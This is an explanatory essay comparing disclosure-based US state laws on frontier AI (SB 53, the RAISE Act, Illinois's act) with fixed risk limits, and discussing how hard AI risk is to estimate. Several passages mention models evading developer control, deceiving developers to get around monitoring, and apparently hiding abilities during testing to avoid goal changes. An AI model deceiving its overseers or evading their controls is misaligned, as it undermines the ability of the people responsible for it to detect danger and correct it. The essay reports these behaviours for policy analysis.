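# Regulating AI by disclosure when safe risk limits are not yet known

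## What do "risk threshold" and "transparency obligation" mean, and why are they set against each other?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers who regulate them worry mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A legislature can set a level of danger in advance and forbid developers to exceed it. Or it can leave the level unspecified and require developers to publish how they judge danger, what their tests found and what has gone wrong.

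California, New York and Illinois have all chosen since 2025 to regulate AI by disclosure. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies had already promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the text let each company choose what its thresholds would measure. People in this debate use "threshold" for several different things, which causes a good deal of confusion.

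### Risk, capability and compute

A **risk threshold** is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which risk is unacceptable. Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. British nuclear regulators set two levels for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from each plant. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Industries with two such levels usually require operators between them to keep reducing risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.

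An AI risk threshold might forbid any model from raising the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no AI company that appeared to have a clear limit of this form. A risk threshold needs both a likelihood and a severity, so "more than 50 deaths" isn't one because it gives only the severity.

A **capability threshold** is a stated ability of a model that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon. Developers can test for this fairly directly by setting the model tasks and grading its answers, without guessing how many terrorists would use the model or how well hospitals would cope. But ability is only an indirect measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies tended to consider whether a capability could lead to disaster but not how likely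 that was, which can make a threshold too strict. The labels are also unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy, for example, called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. The measure is useful because developers know the number before training starts. But computation only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want compute thresholds used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a model may be released.

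Their own proposal is to decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that level, and then test for those capabilities. They would use risk estimates to inform the decision but not to determine it, because they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that.

### Who the law covers, and what it forbids

Statutes use two kinds of threshold. A **scope threshold** decides who or what a law covers, and forbids nothing by itself. A **fixed limit** is a level of risk, capability or compute, written into law in advance, that a developer may not exceed. In road law, the weight above which a lorry driver needs a special licence is a scope threshold, and the weight above which no lorry may cross a certain bridge is a fixed limit.

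A law can use the same number as a scope threshold or as a fixed limit. "This act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations" sets a scope threshold, and a developer who exceeds it must complete the paperwork the act requires. Exceeding the number is itself illegal when the law sets a fixed limit, as in "No one may train a model with more than 10^26 operations."

A law can have many scope thresholds but no fixed limit on risk. One example is California's transparency law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

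That last definition looks a lot like a risk threshold, but while it specifies a severity, in place of a likelihood it has only the words "foreseeable and material". More importantly, it is there to define what developers must report on. The act does not forbid releasing a model that carries such a risk. The thresholds that affect a release are the developer's own, and the act requires large developers to describe how they define and assess them.

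Scope thresholds still matter because the law's duties don't apply to models that fall outside them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, cites outside estimates that only three models were above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, with around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that California's governor convened, calls scope thresholds imperfect but necessary and says the state should be able to change both the number and what it measures. In the EU, the AI Office can designate a model for coverage even if it falls below the threshold.

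### What a transparency obligation contains

A **transparency obligation** is a legal duty to publish information or report it to the state, without a duty to keep risk below a stated level. The details vary by law, but the same few parts recur.

The central document is the **safety framework**, in which a developer publishes how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks, including its capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow when a model crosses them. In California, a large developer must also comply with its own framework. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

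With each new model, a large developer also provides a model report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Unlike the framework, which describes the company's general practices, this report covers what the company did for that particular model.

Incident reports go to the state. California, Illinois and New York all give developers 24 hours to report an imminent danger of death or serious injury. For other critical safety incidents, California allows 15 days from discovery.

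Finally, whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing employees who report serious danger or a breach of the law. It matters more here than in most fields because the company writes nearly everything else a regulator receives. But CSIS found that New York's legislators included it in an early version of their bill and later removed it.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. California also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company may therefore lawfully run a large risk if it follows its own framework, makes the required disclosures and doesn't mislead anyone about them.

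### The case for disclosure first, and the case for limits now

The argument for starting with disclosure is that a limit set in ignorance will be wrong and hard to remove. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. On this view, a transparency law gathers evidence for better rules later. John Bailey makes a similar case in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

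A badly placed limit can be both too broad and too narrow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the worry that a compute threshold could cover developers far from the frontier and miss small models that gain worrying abilities through efficient training. It is also unclear what a limit would measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that nobody has a settled method for telling whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify or disprove.

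The argument for limits is that disclosure alone lets each company decide how much danger the public bears. *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* (Freese, 2026) argues that if the company defines the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, pays the cost of stopping and decides what happens next, society is relying on voluntary restraint. That restraint may hold as long as safety is also profitable. The people who would die in an attack have no say in the company's decision to release. For this reason Koessler and colleagues, though cautious about risk estimates, regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is too much. They add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to accept whatever level of risk it ends up with.

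Advocates of limits also doubt that disclosure rules make companies keep even their own promises. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations. But Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that it is still enforcing definitions of safety that come partly from the companies. Some in the industry now want the state to set the limits. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in December 2026 that governments will need to "define the safe frontier" in law in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten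 Rules* (2026).

These arguments are compatible, since legislators could pick a bad number and companies a self-serving one. Cotra accepts much of both. In her view, the industry will probably need shared standards enforced on everyone, but the evidence for writing them doesn't exist yet. People who hold this view still disagree about when to set the standards and who decides on releases until then.

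The fear of locking in a mistake applies most to compute limits, which become outdated as training gets more efficient. It applies least to risk thresholds, because they set an outcome and let developers choose how to reach it. But risk is also the hardest quantity to measure, so risk thresholds are the hardest limits to enforce.

A legislature can combine risk thresholds with transparency obligations. It can require developers to publish thresholds that they set themselves, as California did. A **developer-set threshold** has some legal force, since the company must follow the threshold until revising it. A legislature can also pair disclosure with a limit set by law, as would a bill that California legislators introduced on December 7, 2026. It combines transparency requirements with a cap on computing resources, as White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety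 bills*. The cap applies to computation that developers use for AI research, and the government could move some of the bill's limits over time, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz would not have supported a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly, but supports this one because of the greater urgency he now sees.

### One model under both kinds of law

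Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model called Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its testers find that Heron can help a trained biologist complete a difficult step in making a dangerous virus, but can't guide a beginner through the whole process. The company's risk team estimates that releasing Heron would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people by 0.01 to 1 percentage points. The range is wide because the team must guess how many people would try, and how many would have succeeded without Heron.

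A law like California's covers Heron based on both its compute and the company's revenue. The company's framework sets the threshold at enough help to get a beginner through every step, and Heron provides less than that. The company publishes a summary of its tests and puts Heron on sale. The release is lawful even if the true figure is a full percentage point. If someone later uses Heron in an attack, the company must report it to the state.

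Now suppose the framework had set the threshold at giving help to a trained biologist. Heron would exceed that threshold, and the company would have to apply whatever safeguards its framework prescribes. It could also rewrite the framework, publish its reasons and release Heron under the new version.

A law with a fixed limit might instead forbid the release of any model that raises the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Heron's estimated range runs from a tenth of that limit to ten times it. If the developer has to prove that Heron is under the limit, it can't release the model until safeguards cut the top of the range tenfold. If the regulator has to prove that Heron is over the limit, the developer can probably release it, since the bottom of the range is well below the limit. The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the limit in this case. The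 limit also gives the company a new reason to produce a low estimate, a danger that Koessler and colleagues raise against risk thresholds in general.

A fixed limit on capability would be easier to apply. If the law bars any model that gives trained biologists material help with such a virus, Heron can't go on sale. But if it later turned out that would-be attackers could get the same help from a textbook, the ban would stand until legislators changed it.

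Finally, suppose a rival developer matches Heron's abilities with a model trained using 8 × 10^25 operations, and has no larger model. California's duties would not apply to that developer. A legal ceiling of 10^26 operations would also allow its model, though it would have blocked Heron before anyone knew what Heron could do. Limits on risk and capability would catch the rival's model, but only if the law containing them had a scope threshold low enough to include it.

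## What do the transparency laws require, and what limits did they leave out?

New York and Illinois copied much of their wording from California's SB 53, so all three state laws reflect choices that California's legislators made in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

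Legislators in California and New York had already passed bills that went further. California's SB 1047 of 2024 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would both have made it illegal to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of disaster. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislators later repealed the RAISE Act's clause.

### Who has duties under SB 53, and for which dangers

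SB 53 puts duties on "frontier developers" and "large frontier developers", according to the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can pass the threshold by further training a model it already has. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

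Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller one must publish a short report with each new model, covering things like the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that break these rules. Presumably few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford to train such a model, so the gap probably doesn't matter much yet.

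The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than its headline figures of 50 people or $1 billion suggest. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
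- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and doesn't count a fall in share value as damage. The single-incident condition leaves out harms that accumulate across incidents. A model that committed a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

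### The framework and whose thresholds it contains

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten matters. It must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds for danger, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors and incorporates existing standards. The remaining matters are the security of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

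The act lets developers decide how much danger is acceptable. Its item on thresholds refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. No section of the act states how capable a model may be, how likely a disaster may be, or which tests a company must run. Before the final vote, the legislature's analysts told members that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). According to the act's opening findings, collective safety will depend partly on "due care", but no operative section requires it.

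The duty to comply is enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to withholding a model until a particular safeguard works, and the company releases the model without that safeguard, the attorney general can sue. The release would not violate this duty if the company had never made that commitment.

The act requires a company to review its framework every year, and the company can also change it between reviews. The company has 30 days to publish a changed version, so the act seems to let it loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change to the public a few weeks later. However, it must publish the report on the new model by the day of release.

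### Reports and deadlines

That report can form part of a system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. A company can publish the report when it releases the model. The act does not give officials time to read the report first or any power to object to the release.

Releasing a model means making it available to third parties, so a company can use a new model internally without publishing a report on it. For internal use, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. An earlier draft of the bill would have made companies disclose the assessments publicly, but legislators removed that requirement, according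 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The deadlines for incident reports, 24 hours for imminent danger and 15 days otherwise, look strict until one reads what counts as an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
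- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, only the item on deception covers a near miss. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Heron, the imaginary model that can help a trained biologist with a dangerous virus. If nobody has been hurt yet, the company has no incident to report. The 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury doesn't apply either, because the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident.

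Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, however, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated.

### Honesty, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 also bars large developers from making misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. When a company redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

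The whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager with evidence of a breach of the act, or of a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

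Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which rises with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is uncertain. It also doesn't expressly let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release. Courts can issue orders to protect whistleblowers, but the act provides only a fine for other violations.

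### The ban that Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger law a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It would also have barred the developer from using such a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

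The bill didn't define "unreasonable", so it set no fixed limit on risk. If the attorney general sued, a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill listed some factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of rivals, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

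Heron's estimated risk is 0.01 to 1 percentage points a year. Under SB 53, the company compares that risk with its own threshold and doesn't have to assess it further if the threshold is high enough. Under SB 1047, the company would also have had to consider whether a court might find the risk unreasonable, and a lax protocol would have counted against it. But it couldn't have known before release how a court would rule. A full percentage point would be hard to defend, while a hundredth of a point might or might not be acceptable for a very useful model.

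As worded, the ban applied if an unreasonable risk existed, whether or not the developer had been careless, so a company that tested thoroughly and still missed a danger could arguably have broken it.

Besides the ban, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to have a way to shut it down fully. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement to the attorney general. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. The bill covered models trained from scratch only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first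 violation involving such a model would have been more than $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

A smaller provision of SB 1047 would have required companies to state their protocols' requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether a company had complied. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but doesn't require the framework to be precise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

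Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether people were using it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any solution to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

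He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "severe consequences for bad actors" should be clear and enforceable.

Newsom's veto message is weak evidence that legal limits on risk are premature. He never discussed the ban on unreasonable risk, and his complaint about the scope threshold applies almost word for word to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. That law also starts at 10^26 operations and applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. His two decisions can still be consistent, because a badly drawn threshold does less damage when the companies it covers only have to publish documents and keep their own promises. But that argument only supports light duties while the scope is uncertain. It leaves open whether a ban on unreasonable risk would be a good idea with a better threshold.

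### What California cut in 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener drafted SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. The new bill had no ban on releases, but it started out stronger than the final law. To address opponents' concerns, legislators made many cuts, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September 2025. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and restricted several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

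They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

Anthropic and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill in that form. Two industry bodies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet wanted further amendments.

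### How New York lost its release clause

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own ban in the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025). It provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human committed it. "Deploy" covered both releasing a model and using it within the company, except for purposes such as research and testing.

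The act limited developers' responsibility for harm caused by other people. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They also had to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek a court order.

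Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, only after she and the legislature agreed to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

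New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. These changes go beyond the clarifications the memorandum described. The new text drops the ban on releases and the separate duty to implement safeguards against unreasonable risk. It adopts California's clause on thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and narrower list of incidents. It also lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

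Hochul had a point about specificity, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and a company could fairly ask what it meant. Legislators deleted the phrase, though they could have defined it, listed relevant considerations as SB 1047 did, or let an agency issue guidance.

New York's law kept or added some provisions that California's lacks. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, and must describe their practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. It can also write rules, including ones that require further reporting or publication. But the final act has no whistleblower protections or outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

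The amended act still contains one outright prohibition on operating a frontier model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026. It has California's definitions and threshold clause, New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties, a filing rule like New York's, and whistleblower protections. Companies don't have to publish a framework under the act until January 1, 2028.

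The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither of the other two states requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents and must employ or contract people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

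The audit requirement partly answers ARI's complaint that California has no systematic way to check compliance, and it goes a step beyond the mandatory transparency that John Bailey called the right starting point in his AEI report. But the auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks and reports, which lets the company choose its own thresholds. For Heron, an auditor could confirm that the company set its threshold at guiding a beginner through every step, ran the tests it had described and reported the results accurately. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold should have been lower. SB 1047 also required yearly audits, but those included compliance with its ban on unreasonable risk.

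### The three laws side by side

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
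| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Who sets the risk or capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Legal limit on risk | None | None; repealed in 2026 | None |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when an incident poses imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
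| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency power to add disclosure duties | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three states didn't reach the same answer independently, so their agreement is weaker support for it than it might seem. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the New York amendments reproduced whole paragraphs of it. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states hold about 40% of the American AI market, and Capitol News Illinois (2026) described their shared approach as effectively a national standard.

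None of the three laws expressly empowers an agency to turn that standard into a limit on risk. New York's office comes closest, but the additions described in its rulemaking clause are further reports and publications. A state that wants to prohibit a level of risk will probably have to pass another statute.

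## Why is it hard to say how much AI risk is too much?

To set a fixed limit on risk, a legislature needs to know how large the risk from a model is and to decide how much risk people should accept. The size of the risk is a question of fact. Two experts might disagree about whether a model will cause an extra terrorist attack every fifty years or every five thousand, and evidence could in principle show which of them is right. How much risk to accept is a question of values that no test could settle. Even if the experts agreed on one attack every fifty years, they might disagree about whether a model that speeds up medical research is worth that risk.

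In practice, it is hard to separate how large the risk is from how much of it to accept. Nobody can measure the risk precisely, so lawmakers also have to decide how cautious to be about what they don't know.

### Why a rough estimate may settle nothing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people worldwide want to carry out a biological attack and 1% of them try each year, making ten attempts. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and a new model raises this to 0.3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.03 a year, so the model adds 0.02, or one attack every fifty years.

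Suppose that two of these inputs could each be wrong tenfold in either direction. There might be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 would-be attackers, and the model might add anywhere from 0.02 to 2 percentage points to their success rate. The errors multiply, so the model might add as few as 0.0002 attacks a year or as many as 2. If the law sets a limit of 0.01, the estimate can't show whether the model meets it, because the bottom of the range is a fiftieth of the limit and the top is 200 times the limit.

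The two guesses probably won't both be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the answer narrows to about 0.0008 to 0.5. The limit is still well inside that range. The average is about 0.14, seven times the central estimate, because the high values are much further from the central estimate than the low ones. Legislators would therefore have to specify whether the limit applies to the central estimate, the average or some pessimistic figure.

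Even if better testing showed exactly how much the company's model raised the success rate, uncertainty about the number of attackers would leave a range of 0.002 to 0.2. Companies are also badly placed to count terrorists. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

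This leaves a company a lot of room to get the answer it wants without lying. A team could assume 300 attackers instead of 1,000, and an increase of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.2. Both guesses are defensible, and together they give 0.003 extra attacks a year, well under the limit. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen, producing more of it and releasing it. Presumably an assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total.

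### What the first estimates look like

Since 2024, researchers have begun to estimate these risks numerically. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

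Most of the experts thought that models wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in 2025. The forecast that was easiest to check was therefore badly wrong. That is a reason not to write a figure like 1.5% into law, although it doesn't show that the figure is wrong, since someone can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still understand epidemics. A median also hides disagreement among the experts. Half gave an answer at least that high, half gave one at least that low, and nobody knows which half was closer.

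In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the non-profit SaferAI (2025) broke the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into parts. Its researchers built nine models of cyberattacks, divided each attack into steps, and estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing those of the group, and others came from language models acting as simulated experts. The researchers linked the estimates to AI models' scores on hacking tests and combined them by simulation, so that the results reflected the uncertainty in each estimate. They found that AI made every kind of attack they modelled more effective, though in different ways.

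This approach at least lets critics see which assumption they disagree with. But its inputs are still judgements, and adding simulated experts produces more answers without more evidence about real attackers.

### How tests can miss a capability or overstate it

Capability tests avoid the guesswork about attackers, but they can still mislead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical test for biological weapons risk. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

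A trial like this can't measure success rates as low as those in the invented example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group. In practice, they have to test easier or shorter tasks on which more people succeed and infer what the results mean for a whole attack.

Tests can overstate or understate how much a model would help a real attacker. Volunteers in a simulation may have a working laboratory, harmless materials and no fear of arrest, so their results may overstate the model's help. Written questions can overstate it too, since someone may know the right answer and still fail in the laboratory.

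A real attacker may be more persistent than a model's testers or have more money. Many models now perform better when they use more computation on a task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) is mainly concerned with models that keep improving well beyond the amount of computation per task used in training. Tillman argues that this makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. A company that spends $100 on each attempt may find nothing, while an attacker who spends $10,000 gets a working answer.

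Testers can also miss dangers that come from several models together. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer with a highly capable autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together. The paper also mentions early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers dispute how much those experiments reveal about ordinary use. But if a model did hide an ability during testing, the test results would be falsely reassuring.

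Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends on the testers' creativity. Kasirzadeh (2024) pointed out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that no team can try every possible input, and that real users may behave quite differently from testers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded work on better tests, judged capability evaluations "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

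A failed safety test is usually better evidence than a passed one. If novices complete the dangerous steps with a model's help, they have shown that it can help under those conditions. If they don't, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have tried hard enough. For this reason, Kasirzadeh suggests a precautionary approach to the most capable models, with more conservative thresholds, longer testing and a burden on developers to show safety before each wider release. This would let fewer dangerous models through but delay some harmless ones, and deciding which mistake is worse requires a value judgment.

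### How much is acceptable

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing an acceptable level of risk. One is between harms and benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefits, calculated the revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. The method would work badly for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than the AI developer earns from it.

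Regulators can allow more risk where reducing it is expensive, or they can set an upper limit that applies whatever the cost and consider cost only when risk is below that limit. Because regulators can't be certain which models are dangerous, a strict limit will block some harmless models, and a loose one will allow some harmful ones. Someone who cares more about missed dangers will choose a stricter limit even if they agree with everyone else about the evidence.

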